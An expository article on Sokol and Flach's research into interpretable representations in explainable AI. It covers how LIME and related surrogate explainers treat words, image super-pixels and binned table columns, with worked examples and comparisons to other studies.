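# Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach on interpretable representations in explainable AI

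## What an interpretable representation is and how explainers use it

In explainable artificial intelligence, an interpretable representation is a translation of a data point into parts that a person can understand. Explanation tools need one because the inputs of a predictive model often mean nothing to a reader. An image classifier takes in a grid of colour values, and a text classifier may take in word embeddings, long lists of numbers that encode patterns of word use. A score for the dog's muzzle may help someone understand why a classifier labelled a photograph "Eskimo dog", but a score for a single pixel does not. Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach, computer scientists who began this work at the University of Bristol, study this translation in a preprint, *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (2020), and a longer journal paper, *Interpretable representations in explainable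 AI* (2024). They argue that people who build explanation tools mostly reuse a translation from earlier work without asking whether it suits the problem, and that the explanations are often worse as a result.

### The binary vector and its two mappings

The most common interpretable representation, and the one Sokol and Flach study, is a binary vector. A person or an algorithm divides the data point into $d$ parts, and each entry in the vector is 1 if the corresponding part is present and 0 if it is absent. The data point being explained has all its parts, so its vector is all ones. Each of the other $2^d - 1$ vectors describes a variation with at least one part missing.

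Two mappings connect the vectors to the data. The forward mapping turns a data point into its vector, and the backward mapping turns a vector into a data point. Explainers need the backward mapping because they treat the model as a black box, so they can only send it inputs and record the outputs. Those inputs have to be sentences, pictures or table rows, so explainers must convert each vector into one of these before they can send it to the model.

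The meaning of 1 and 0 depends on the type of data. In a sentence, the parts are usually words, and 0 means the word is removed. In an image, the parts are super-pixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels produced by a segmentation algorithm. A 1 means the patch keeps its original pixels, and a 0 means it is painted over, usually with one colour, because an image classifier cannot accept an image with missing pixels.

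For tables, the explainer takes the extra step of dividing each numerical column into ranges, called bins. It then records only whether a value falls in the same bin as the explained row's value. In Sokol and Flach's example, a feature has bins below 40, from 40 to 80, and from 80 up, and the explained row has the value 70. A row with the value 45 gets a 1, while rows with 10 and 95 both get a 0. Tables are the only kind of data for which an interpretable representation is optional, since people can already understand columns such as height or weight.

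### How LIME turns the vector into an explanation

The best-known tool that works this way is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME is a surrogate explainer, meaning it fits a simple model to the black box's predictions and derives the explanation from that model. Sokol and Flach's *LIMEtree* (2020), a paper on a related explainer, explains the procedure step by step for a photograph.

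1. **Build the representation.** A segmentation algorithm cuts the photograph into patches. Their example, a picture of a dog, has 11 of them, so its vector is a row of eleven ones.
2. **Switch parts off at random.** The explainer draws a large number of vectors. Ribeiro and colleagues choose at random how many parts to keep and then which ones; the version in *LIMEtree* gives every vector the same chance.
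3. **Query the black box.** The explainer maps each vector back to a partly painted-over picture and records the probability that the black box assigns to the class in question. This step can be slow. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes per picture for Google's Inception network.
4. **Weight the samples by closeness.** Variations that keep most of the picture should count for more. In *LIMEtree*, a vector at distance $s$ from the all-ones vector gets the weight $\sqrt{\exp(-(s/0.25)^2)}$. If a picture had four patches and the explainer used cosine distance, a variation that lost one patch would get a weight of about 0.87, and a variation that lost three would get about 0.14.
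5. **Fit a sparse linear model.** Write $z$ for a vector, $h(z)$ for the picture it maps back to, $f$ for the black box's probability and $\pi(z)$ for the weight from step 4. The explainer looks for the coefficients $w_0, \dots, w_d$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(h(z)) - g(z)\bigr)^2, \qquad g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_d z_d .$$

"Sparse" means that only a few coefficients may be nonzero, so that the explanation stays short. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed ten in their image example.

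6. **Read the coefficients as influence.** A positive $w_i$ means that the presence of part $i$ pushes the probability up, and a negative one means that it pushes the probability down. The coefficients are comparable because every entry of the vector has the same range, from 0 to 1.

SHAP, the explainer Lundberg and Lee presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), also assigns scores to parts that can be switched on or off, so its explanations depend on the choice of parts too.

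Suppose a hypothetical sentiment model gives the review "not bad" a 0.8 probability of being positive. It gives "not" alone 0.4, "bad" alone 0.1, and an empty text 0.5. If all four samples count equally, each word's influence in the linear model is the average probability with the word minus the average without it. For "not" that is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. For "bad" it is 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, even though deleting "bad" from the actual review cuts the probability in half. The word adds 0.4 next to "not" and takes away 0.4 on its own, so the two effects cancel when averaged. If the representation instead treats "not bad" as a single part, with the same model and review, only two samples remain and the phrase gets an influence of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

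### From bLIMEy to the 2024 paper

By 2019 several researchers had reported that LIME's explanations were unstable. Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, a workshop paper whose name stands for "build LIME yourself", objected that these studies had not found the root cause. Their own approach was to take the tool apart. They split any surrogate explainer into three modules:

- the interpretable representation, with its mappings between data and vectors;
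- data sampling, which produces variations near the explained data point for the black box to label;
- explanation generation, which covers the weighting, the choice of a simple model, its training and the reading of the result.

A builder can swap the algorithm in one module without changing the others, though some choices constrain others. For text and images, the explainer has to sample from the vectors, because a random grid of pixels or string of characters is meaningless. For tables, it can sample from either the vectors or the original rows.

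The split also made it easier to see when an experiment had changed two things at once. In 2018, Thibault Laugel and colleagues tried to improve LIME on tabular data with a sampler that stays closer to the row being explained, but they ran LIME with its binning turned off. Sokol and colleagues pointed out that this removed the interpretable representation along with the old sampler, so the comparison was unfair. Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues later turned the framework into teaching material. *What and How of Machine Learning Transparency* (2022) describes such techniques as diagnostic tools that become explainers only once people understand their properties and know how to interpret the output.

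The 2020 preprint examined the first of the three modules on its own. It is short, with its experiments and algebra in appendices. The journal *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* received the manuscript of the longer version in March 2021 and accepted it in January 2024. In between, Sokol and Flach expanded the image experiment from eight ways of colouring over a patch to eleven, and from 20 random patterns per setting to 100. They also moved the experiments into the body of the paper, reran the comparison for tables with more variants, and added a section of guidelines for people who build representations, but kept the central argument the same.

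### The thesis

In the words of the 2024 paper, interpretable representations "define the question that these insights answer". They also limit the types of explanation a tool can give and control how complicated the result seems. Anyone who uses a default representation therefore also accepts the question it defines and its unstated assumptions. The defaults Sokol and Flach have in mind are splitting text at spaces, cutting images along visible edges, and dividing numerical columns into bins that hold equal shares of the data. They recognise that these defaults persist because builders want explainers that run on any data set without human help.

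For tabular data, *bLIMEy* had already explained what LIME estimates. If the explained row has a value between 2 and 7, LIME estimates whether a value inside that range has a positive or negative effect on the prediction compared with a value anywhere outside it. This doesn't tell a loan applicant what would happen if the value rose from 6 to 8, because LIME combines the values above 7 with those below 2.

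Ribeiro and colleagues had conceded part of this in 2016, using the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images "retro". No list of super-pixels can explain that prediction, because the sepia tone is a property of the whole image. LIME would still return a list of super-pixels with a weight for each, and a reader could not tell from the list that super-pixels were the wrong parts to use.

The first half of the thesis, that the representation determines which question an explanation answers, is close to true by construction. Each coefficient compares the presence of one part with its absence, so changing the parts or the meaning of absence changes what the coefficient estimates. The "not bad" example shows this without an experiment. How often the usual defaults distort explanations, and by how much, is an empirical question, and the answer could well differ for words, patches and bins.

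The original evaluation of LIME is good evidence for its sampling and fitting, but it could not have exposed a bad choice of parts for the representation. Ribeiro and colleagues trained transparent classifiers that used at most ten features per prediction, and checked how many of those features LIME recovered. On average, it recovered more than 90 per cent of them on both book and DVD reviews. The classifiers took in bags of words, meaning word lists without order, and the representation also consisted of words, so its parts matched the model's real inputs from the start. This kind of problem is why Sokol and Flach want separate tests for the representation, since a score for the whole explainer can hide the weakness of one component.

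### What a representation has to get right

The 2024 paper has no single checklist, but four concerns run through it.

The backward mapping is deterministic if a vector always leads to the same data point. This holds for sentences and pictures as long as the explainer stores the word order or the original pixels and keeps its method of removal fixed. It does not hold for tables, because a bin contains many values and LIME picks one at random. Explanations that change from run to run give readers a reason to distrust all of them. In 2019 and 2020 Sokol and Flach called the desired property bijectiveness, an exact one-to-one match between data points and vectors; in 2024 they wrote "deterministic" instead. The newer word is more accurate because two different vectors can produce the same picture, as when a patch of sky that is already one flat colour is painted with its own average colour.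 A deterministic mapping does not remove all of the randomness, since LIME still draws its vectors by chance. An explainer could avoid this problem with 11 patches by querying all 2,048 vectors, but a sentence of 50 words has about $10^{15}$.

The explainer also has to define what it means for a part to be absent. An influence score compares the part as it is, which Sokol and Flach call the fact, with whatever takes its place, which they call the foil. Text classifiers accept shorter sentences, so for text the foil is deletion. Most image and table models cannot accept incomplete input, so the explainer has to use an information removal proxy, an operation that stands in for deletion. A good proxy hides what the part contained and adds no misleading signal. Sokol and Flach propose checking both properties by observing how the black box's predictions respond, and their image experiments do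 this for different colours painted over parts of the image.

LIME is meant to explain a single prediction, so the representation should also be local, describing the surroundings of one data point. Words and image patches do this automatically because they come from the sentence or picture being explained. Bins usually do not, because a common practice is to cut the columns once for the whole data set and reuse the cuts for every row. Sokol and Flach compare this to taking the patches of one photograph and laying them over unrelated ones. They add that a local explanation may be incomplete.

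Finally, the parts have to make sense to the person who reads the explanation. An algorithm that follows edges may split a dog's face into three patches or join an ear to the snow behind it. Semantic segmentation, which tries to outline whole objects, and outlines drawn by hand appear to give better parts, but both are harder to automate. This concern has the least evidence behind it. The 2024 paper includes no study with human readers, and Sokol and Flach list such studies among their future work.

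## Text and images: what it means for a part to be absent

### Deleting words

Sokol and Flach consider text the least problematic kind of interpretable representation because an explainer can delete words outright. They also say that deleting words fits the way people understand language, and that spaces already show where one part ends and the next begins. They ran no experiments on text because there are so many ways to split it that they thought a narrow study would reveal little.

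How an explainer splits text can still change the explanation. The parts, called tokens, may be single words, word stems, runs of neighbouring words, or groups of non-adjacent words. Splitting text into single words loses the information in word order, and Sokol and Flach suggest adding runs of words to recover some of it. They also treat removing stop words (very common words such as "the") as part of building the representation. Some stop-word lists include "not", and an explainer that removes "not" cannot score it.

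For the earlier "not bad" review, a model might give the full phrase a score of 0.7, "bad" alone 0.1, "not" alone 0.4 and an empty text 0.5. If the four samples count equally, a linear surrogate gives "not" an influence of +0.25 and "bad" an influence of −0.05. If "not bad" is a single token, its influence is +0.20. The word-by-word explanation suggests that "bad" counts slightly against this review, yet deleting "bad" would lower the score from 0.7 to 0.4.

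The weighting of the samples can matter as much as the tokens. For a two-word text, LIME's default formula, given in Mardaoui and Garreau's *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), assigns a weight of 1 to the full phrase, about 0.50 to each single word, and about 0.0003 to the empty text. With these weights, the empty text has almost no effect on the surrogate, and the influence of "bad" rises from −0.05 to +0.30, even though the model, the tokens and the four scores are unchanged. Mardaoui and Garreau saw a similar reversal in a real document when the bandwidth changed, which controls how fast the weights fall as words are removed. The word "came" had a negative influence at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. LIME's default is 0.25, and they knew of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

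Their analysis also shows that deleting a word does not always isolate its effect. LIME removes all copies of a word together, so "good" gets one importance score in "a good cast but not a good film", even though the first copy is praise and the second is negated. Many classifiers also use normalised TF-IDF, which scores each word by how often it occurs in the document and how rare it is elsewhere, then rescales the scores so that the sum of their squares is 1. In a text of two words with equal raw scores, each word gets about 0.71. When the explainer deletes one, the classifier receives a score of 1 for the other, even though the explainer did not change that word.

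Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME gives large weights to the words that decide the prediction of a simple decision tree. For a linear model, LIME's weight for a word is roughly the model's coefficient multiplied by the word's TF-IDF score. These results support some of Sokol and Flach's confidence in text, but they do not establish how well deleting words works for a large neural network. The network's training data may not include a review that consists only of the word "not", so its score for that fragment may reveal little about the word's role in a full sentence.

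### Painting over patches

This problem is harder to avoid with image classifiers. Convolutional networks, which dominated image classification when LIME appeared, slide small filters across a complete grid of pixels, so the explainer must fill in any part it removes. Sokol and Flach focus on the method they attribute to LIME, which fills each removed super-pixel with its own average colour.

Replacing a patch with its average colour hides little when the patch is already nearly uniform, like clear sky or a blurred background. If the explainer removes every patch this way, the picture becomes a mosaic of itself, and smaller patches preserve more of the original. Outlines can also survive, because many segmentation algorithms cut along visible edges and the patches on either side often have different average colours.

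In the 2024 paper, Sokol and Flach illustrate this with a photograph of a husky cut into 11 patches, called super-pixels. Their classifier gives the original picture an 84% probability of being an "Eskimo dog". They hide every patch except one. The probability drops only to 78% when the hidden patches are filled with average colours, but to 56% when each gets its own random colour and to 15% when all of them are black. The 56% figure comes from one set of random colours, so another set could give a different result.

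This difference affects the explanation because the surrogate divides these changes among the patches. If the patches contributed independently, the influences of the ten hidden patches would add up to 0.06 with average colours and 0.69 with black. A reader of the average-colour explanation might conclude that almost nothing outside the remaining patch affected the prediction.

### The ImageNet experiment

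To see whether the husky was typical, Sokol and Flach ran a larger experiment on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They resized each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and used Inception v3, a convolutional network, as the black box. They divided the pictures into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 patches using SLIC, an algorithm that clusters pixels by colour.

They compared 11 ways of colouring the hidden patches:

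- six fixed colours: black, white, red, green, blue and pink;
- the average colour of each patch;
- four random schemes, which differ in whether the patches share a colour and in how often the explainer draws a new one.

For each picture and colouring, Sokol and Flach increased the number of hidden patches one at a time, from none to all, and tried 100 random choices of patches at each step. They measured the squared change in the network's probability for its original top class. A low error means the network can still make much the same prediction. For the husky, this error would be 0.0036 with average colours, 0.078 with random patches and 0.48 with black.

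Average colours produced a lower error than any other method, so they were the least effective at hiding the class. The gap grew as the number of patches increased, as one would expect if smaller patches are more uniform. The other ten methods gave very similar results. Giving each patch its own random colour preserved negligibly more information than using one colour for all patches.

This is good evidence that average colours leave more of the original prediction intact, at least for this network and these pictures. It is weaker evidence about explanations, because the experiment did not compare the influences a surrogate would assign. If average colours shrank every influence by the same proportion, the patches would keep their ranking. The husky example suggests that the shrinkage can be severe, but it does not show whether the ranking changes.

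### Hidden information or an unfamiliar picture

The squared error also mixes two effects. Painting over a patch may hide something the network relied on, or it may make the picture so unlike the training photographs that the network responds to the paint itself. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the distortion from the second effect missingness bias.

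They blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet pictures and gave the results to ResNet-50, another convolutional network. It labelled a picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. When they hid a random half of each picture, the network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze" and "carton". Its predictions also changed quickly when they hid the least relevant squares first. The loss of information does not explain this well, because those squares should have contained little that the network needed.

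Jain and colleagues found the same bias in Inception v3, the network Sokol and Flach used, and with SLIC super-pixels and several other fill colours, but it was weaker for very large squares. Sokol and Flach's finest setting, 40 patches, corresponds to squares about 35 pixels wide in Jain and colleagues' pictures, and their three coarsest settings correspond to squares wider than 56 pixels, the largest size Jain and colleagues tested. Missingness bias therefore probably accounts for some of the error Sokol and Flach measured, but less than the results for 16-pixel squares would suggest.

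Blurring shows that the two effects are hard to separate. Jain and colleagues found less bias when they blurred a region than when they filled it with a colour unrelated to the picture. But they could still roughly recognise a completely blurred picture, so blurring also leaked information. Average colours may do both too, in which case their low error would come partly from reducing bias and partly from failing to hide the patch.

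Sokol and Flach found that fixed colours had similar effects on average. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fixed colours, including black, white, red, green and blue, and found that the patches ranked highest under different colours agreed only slightly more than random explanations would. These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because two colours can lower the probability by the same amount on average and still lead LIME to highlight different patches. Some of the disagreement between colours may also be sampling noise, because LIME scored 196 patches per picture from 1,000 samples.

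Sokol and Flach warn that their result may not carry over to other networks and image collections, and advise builders to repeat the test on their own data. A color that works well on average may not suit a particular picture. Black and white performed almost identically in their experiment, but covering the snow behind a husky with white would do little to hide it.

Vision transformers can process an image with parts of it actually removed. These networks cut a picture into squares, turn each square into a token that records its position, and process the tokens as a set. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens for the hidden squares. As more squares were removed, the network kept its original prediction much longer than ResNet-50 did, and when its prediction did change, it was usually to a related class. Sokol and Flach's statement that vision models cannot handle missing pixels is therefore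 too broad. Dropping tokens requires access to the inside of the network, so it cannot be done with a black box. Blacking out pixels is still possible in that case, and it caused much less bias in the transformer than in ResNet-50.

Another option is to train the network on partly hidden pictures. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the squares blacked out, the bias fell and LIME's explanations became distinguishable from random ones. But the explanations then describe the retrained network, which may not behave like the one already in use.

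### The wolf, the husky and the snow

Sokol and Flach use their findings to question one of the best-known demonstrations of LIME. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

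They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier had got two of them wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the background.

Sokol and Flach object that the average colour of a snowy patch is off-white, which still looks like snow. Hiding the patch with that colour would barely change the prediction, so LIME would probably miss the snow's effect. They did not rerun the 2016 classifier, so this is an inference from their own husky picture and the ImageNet experiment.

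The objection is hard to apply to the original study for two reasons. First, the 2016 paper describes an absent super-pixel as "grayed out" and does not mention average colours. If Ribeiro and colleagues used a single grey, hiding the snow would have changed the picture considerably. Second, if they used average colours, LIME should have understated the importance of snow, but the explanations led nearly all of the students to notice it.

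The claim that the classifier relied on snow does not depend on LIME, because Ribeiro and colleagues built that flaw into the training data and saw its effect on the 60 extra pictures. The student test does not show how much the explanations helped, since no comparison group looked at the same ten pictures twice without them. Some students might have spotted the snow on a second look.

The objection is more convincing as a warning about new uses of LIME. When LIME explains the classification of a snowy picture by replacing parts of it with their average colour, a low score for the snow is weak evidence that the classifier ignores snow.

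### Better patches and better fillings

In their 2020 preprint, Sokol and Flach suggest remedies that change what goes into a hidden patch, such as covering it with another object or using inpainting, which fills the gap with what one would expect to see there. Both avoid a conspicuous block of colour, but they work best when each patch contains a whole object. Inpainting could also fail on the wolf pictures, because the most natural fill for a gap in a snowy field is more snow. The explanation would then depend on the inpainting program as well as on the classifier, because it would compare the original patch with the program's replacement.

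Other remedies change the patches. Sokol and Flach suggest letting users merge super-pixels, including ones that do not touch, so that the whole background can become a single part. Suppose a classifier gives "wolf" 0.9 if either of two snowy patches is visible and 0.3 if neither is. A linear surrogate that weights all pictures equally gives each patch an influence of 0.3. If it gives most of the weight to pictures with at most one patch hidden, both influences fall to almost zero, because either patch is enough. Merging the patches gives the snow an influence of 0.6 under either weighting. Merging takes human effort, though, and Sokol and Flach doubt that it can scale without a specific application in mind.

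In *ExpLIMEable*, Laguna, Heidenreich and colleagues built an interactive tool that explains a classifier of brain tumours in MRI scans. Users can choose between four segmentation algorithms, adjust their settings and compare the resulting explanations. The tool hides patches by painting them black, which may be a poor choice for parts of a scan that are already black, just as white is a poor choice for hiding snow.

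In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) added semantic segmentation to LIME to get whole-object patches automatically. Their method, DSEG-LIME, uses Segment Anything (SAM), a model trained on a very large set of images to outline objects. DSEG-LIME discards tiny segments, arranges the rest in a hierarchy (a door belongs to a car, for example), and starts with the largest objects. It assigns any leftover pixels to the nearest segment. If the user wants more detail, it can split the most influential objects into their components and run LIME again.

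Knab and colleagues compared SAM with four conventional segmentation algorithms on 100 ImageNet pictures, adjusting the settings so that each produced a similar number of patches. In one test, they hid the patches that LIME had highlighted and counted how often the prediction changed. A higher count suggests that LIME had found the patches the prediction depended on. The table gives the results for standard LIME with SAM and with SLIC.

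| Classifier | DSEG-LIME | LIME with SLIC |
|---|---:|---:|
| EfficientNetB4 | 72 | 39 |
| ResNet-101 | 56 | 40 |
| ViT-384 (a vision transformer) | 82 | 74 |
| ConvNeXt | 67 | 64 |

DSEG-LIME did better on all four classifiers, but its lead ranged from only 3 pictures to 33. Its highlighted patches were also somewhat larger, so hiding them removed more of the picture. Another test on EfficientNetB4 hid the patches one at a time, starting with the most important, and measured how much confidence the classifier retained. Standard LIME scored 1.12 with SAM and 0.81 with SLIC, where lower is better, but three modified versions of LIME did better with SAM than with SLIC.

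People preferred the new patches when Knab and colleagues asked 87 online participants to rate explanations of 20 pictures from 1 to 5. DSEG-LIME averaged 4.16, and the best conventional algorithm averaged 3.25. This is direct evidence for Sokol and Flach's view that whole objects make better parts for human readers. It does not show that the explanations were more accurate, because participants judged only how well the highlighted areas fitted the predicted class. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can seem intuitive without reflecting how the model works.

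DSEG-LIME also leaves the problem of absence unsolved, because Knab and colleagues still filled hidden patches with their average colour. Better outlines could make this worse in some pictures, because painting over a guitar that SAM has traced accurately leaves a flat shape that still looks like a guitar. Knab and colleagues recognise that the choice of filling can bias their tests, and suggest that future versions use a generative model to create more neutral replacements.

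## Tables: how binning and on/off coding lose information

As with images, the explainer cannot delete part of a table row. Instead, it replaces a value with one from a different range as a proxy for removing information. Sokol and Flach consider the resulting representation by far the most complicated of the three and doubt that its meaning is obvious to a lay reader.

### From numbers to bins to on/off codes

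Sokol and Flach reject coding numerical columns by exact match because people tend to think in categories such as "high sugar content". If an explainer used exact matches for a product with 70 g of sugar per 100 g, only products with exactly 70 g would get a 1, and products with 69 g and 0 g would both get a 0.

The usual explainer instead cuts the column into bins (discretisation) and then reduces the bins to on/off codes (binarisation). In the earlier example, with cuts at 40 and 80 and an explained value of 70, values from 40 up to 80 become 1 and all others become 0.

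Both steps lose information. After discretisation, 41 and 79 look the same. After binarisation, 5 and 95 also look the same, although they lie on opposite sides of the explained value. If a model rejects applicants who score below 40 and accepts those who score above 80, "absent" covers both rejections and acceptances.

The loss grows quickly with the number of columns. Two columns with three bins each divide the data space into nine hyper-rectangles, but there are only four on/off codes. The code (1,1) covers the explained row's hyper-rectangle, (1,0) and (0,1) cover two each, and (0,0) covers the other four. Ten columns with four bins each define about a million hyper-rectangles but only 1,024 codes. Binarisation loses no information only if every column has at most two bins or categories.

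Sokol and Flach accept some loss of information, since a shorter description is easier to read, but they want the explainer to discard only what is redundant. They suggest giving every range a lower and an upper limit, so that "absent" does not include extreme values unlike anything in the data. They also suggest letting one part combine several ranges, including ones that are not next to each other.

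### A measure of faithfulness

To compare ways of cutting up a table, Sokol and Flach measure how uniform the black box's predictions are within each hyper-rectangle. For a classifier that outputs only a label, they use Gini impurity. If $p_H(c)$ is the share of rows in hyper-rectangle $H$ with label $c$, then

$$L_G(H) = \sum_c p_H(c)\,\bigl(1 - p_H(c)\bigr).$$

This is 0 when all the rows have the same label and 0.5 when two labels are equally common. For numerical predictions, including probabilities, they use the mean squared error around the hyper-rectangle's average prediction $\bar y_H$:

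$$L_{MSE}(H) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{(x,y)\in H} (y - \bar y_H)^2 .$$

The overall score is an average weighted by the number of rows in each hyper-rectangle, and lower is better:

$$Q = \frac{\sum_H |H|\,L(H)}{\sum_H |H|}.$$

Suppose a table has one column with the values 1 to 8, and the black box predicts red for 1 to 3 and green for 4 to 8. Quartile bins put two values in each bin: 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. Only the 3–4 bin contains both colors. Its impurity is 0.5 and it holds a quarter of the rows, so the overall score is 0.125.

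If the explained value is 5, on/off coding keeps the bin 5–6 and merges the others into one group of three reds and three greens. This group has an impurity of 0.5 and holds three quarters of the rows, so the score rises to 0.375. A class-aware cut at 3.5 separates the colours perfectly and creates only two bins, so on/off coding merges nothing and the score stays at 0.

| Way of dividing the values 1 to 8 | Impurity |
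|---|---:|
| No cuts | 0.469 |
| Quartile bins | 0.125 |
| Quartile bins, on/off around 1 | 0.208 |
| Quartile bins, on/off around 4 | 0.458 |
| Quartile bins, on/off around 5 | 0.375 |
| Class-aware cut at 3.5, before and after on/off coding | 0 |

How much information is lost depends on which row is being explained. Around the value 4, which is closest to the change from red to green, the on/off code is barely better than no cuts.

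Class-aware cuts do not always stop on/off coding from mixing classes. If the black box predicts red for 1–2, green for 3–6 and red again for 7–8, cuts at 2.5 and 6.5 give three pure bins. On/off coding around 5 still scores 0, because both merged bins are red. Coding around 1 merges four greens with two reds, which raises the score to 0.333. Sokol and Flach describe a similar case with two columns, where binarisation groups a red hyper-rectangle with two green ones that the original cuts had separated from it.

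The measure also tends to give finer divisions lower (better) scores, because splitting a region can never raise the score. Eight bins with one value each would score a perfect 0 but give a reader no useful information, so a score means little without the number of regions.

### One set of bins for every row

An explainer can set its bins globally, from the whole data set, or locally, from the neighbourhood of the row being explained. LIME's default quartile bins are global, so only the on/off code changes from row to row.

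Sokol and Flach compare this to reusing one photograph's patches on another to show why it is a problem. The patches follow the edges in the first photograph, but the second has edges in different places. Likewise, the points at which a model changes its prediction may differ from row to row. Suppose a lender's model accepts salaried applicants with incomes above 30,000 and self-employed applicants with incomes above 60,000. A cut at 30,000 works for salaried applicants but not for self-employed ones, and quartile cuts may match neither threshold.

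The comparison with images is somewhat too harsh, because an income of 30,000 means much the same in every row, while a given pixel position may show a dog in one picture and sky in another. Shared bins can therefore be readable even when they fit the model badly.

In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, apart from sampling noise, LIME with global bins gives the same explanation for any two rows that fall in the same bins. With cuts at 40 and 80, rows with the values 41 and 79 get identical explanations if their other values also share bins, but a row with 81 may get a very different one. Garreau and von Luxburg see some merit in this, because small changes within a bin don't affect the explanation, but they think the jumps at the boundaries could account for some of the instability that other researchers had reported. They suggest more, narrower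 bins when the exact value matters. Narrower bins would make "present" more specific, but "absent" would then cover even more of the column.

LIME's samples are not very local either. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), an earlier Sokol and Flach paper, notes that sampling from the bins produces something closer to a global neighbourhood, which LIME offsets by giving closer samples more weight. According to Garreau and von Luxburg's description of the algorithm, LIME picks one of the four bins at random in each column, so with ten columns a sample has about a one-in-a-million chance of landing in the explained row's own hyper-rectangle. With the default of 5,000 samples, a typical run would include no such row except the original, which limits how much the weighting can help.

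The weights do little to correct this. They depend only on how many of a sample's columns fall outside the explained row's bins. With the bandwidth Garreau and von Luxburg give, a sample outside those bins in every column still has a weight of about 0.51, compared with 1 for a sample inside them all. The slightly narrower bandwidth in LIME's documentation would make it about 0.41. Either way, LIME fits the surrogate largely to rows that share few bins with the row being explained.

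### Mapping a code back to a row

To turn a code back into a row, the explainer picks one of the other bins at random for each 0 and draws a value from it. A 1 identifies the bin but not the value, so the explainer has to draw a value there too. Even the all-ones code may therefore produce a row that differs from the original, with 45 in place of 70, for example.

LIME draws the bin first and derives both the on/off code and the new value from it. Sokol and colleagues explain that this avoids impossible samples that fall in two bins of the same column. LIME draws the value from a normal distribution fitted to the training data in the bin and truncated at the bin's edges. *Explainability Fact Sheets* describes a uniform draw instead. LIME's *Releases* page records a switch to the truncated normal, which may be why the descriptions differ.

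In the example with the values 1 to 8, the color can depend on which value is drawn. When the explained value is 5, a code of 0 can lead to the bin 1–2 (both red), 3–4 (one red, one green) or 7–8 (both green). If every bin and every value within it is equally likely, the code gives red half the time and green the other half.

More samples can reduce this noise. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows, and they recommend taking as many as possible. But a larger sample only gives a more precise average over the reds and greens. It cannot show that the low values were red and the high ones green, because the code no longer distinguishes them.

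In *bLIMEy*, Sokol and colleagues had proposed a way to avoid the backward mapping. The explainer can sample complete rows, send them to the black box, and then convert them to bins and on/off codes. If it keeps each row paired with its code, it never has to reconstruct a row from its code. The sampling is still random, so two runs will match exactly only if they use the same random seed.

The drawback, according to Sokol and colleagues, is that the explainer loses the locality it got from sampling in the interpretable representation. They recommend methods designed to sample near the explained row, such as Growing Spheres or MixUp. The sample must also contain rows with clearly different predictions for the surrogate to learn anything. They compared several samplers on the Iris flower data, using two measurements and 150 samples around one flower. They warn that some samplers may have trouble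 reaching the nearest decision boundary when the explained row is far from it.

*Explainability Fact Sheets* remarks that sampling from bins looks global, which is hard to reconcile with this account of the loss. Both can be true if "local" has two meanings. The on/off code is local because it describes every row relative to the explained one, but the rows may be far from it. An explainer that samples rows first mainly loses variety, since drawing bins at random guarantees plenty of rows on both sides of each boundary.

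A local sampler may also never leave a wide bin. Suppose the explained value is 60, its bin runs from 40 to 80, and the sampler stays within 10 of 60. Every sampled value is then coded as 1, so the surrogate cannot estimate the effect of leaving the bin. Sampling rows first therefore works best when the bins are local too.

### Trees against quartiles on four data sets

Sokol and Flach tested class-aware binning by comparing quartile bins with the regions created by a decision tree. A decision tree splits the data repeatedly, one column at a time, and each split is chosen to make the labels within the resulting groups more uniform. The final groups, called leaves, are also hyper-rectangles, but the tree can divide one part of the data space finely and leave another whole.

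Sokol and Flach used two classification data sets (wine and breast cancer) and two regression data sets (Boston house prices and diabetes). For each, they fitted trees with different numbers of leaves and compared the trees' impurity with that of the quartile bins, before and after on/off coding. They ran the global versions on the whole data set and the local versions on only the rows within a certain distance of the explained row, repeating the local calculation for every row.

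In the 2020 preprint, that distance was 60% of the largest distance between any two rows, and the quartile bins were always global. Sokol and Flach thought the local trees were at a disadvantage because they learned from only part of the data. But the trees were also scored on that same part, which should have helped them. The 2024 version is fairer because it adds local quartile bins. It also reduces the distance to 30%.

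Sokol and Flach report that trees needed far fewer regions to reach a comparable impurity. For the two regression data sets, the 2024 paper gives the number of leaves at which the trees overtook quartile binning. These figures use the bins before on/off coding. That makes the comparison harder for the trees, because on/off coding can only make the quartile score worse.

| Data set and scope | Quartile regions in use | Tree leaves needed | Leaves as a share of regions |
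|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Boston housing, global | 441 | 80 | 18% |
| Boston housing, local | 337 | 64 | 19% |
| Diabetes, global | 428 | 224 | 52% |
| Diabetes, local | 245 | 112 | 46% |

The tree's advantage is large on the housing data and much smaller on the diabetes data. The diabetes data has 442 rows, so at least 414 of the 428 occupied regions contain a single row, and a region with one row has a squared error of 0 whatever its label. The tree has about two rows per leaf. Neither division would be much use to a reader, and the comparison is close to a test of which method memorises the data with fewer regions. The tree's result is more impressive on the housing data, which has 506 rows, because it has about six rows per leaf, while at least 376 of the quartile regions contain only one.

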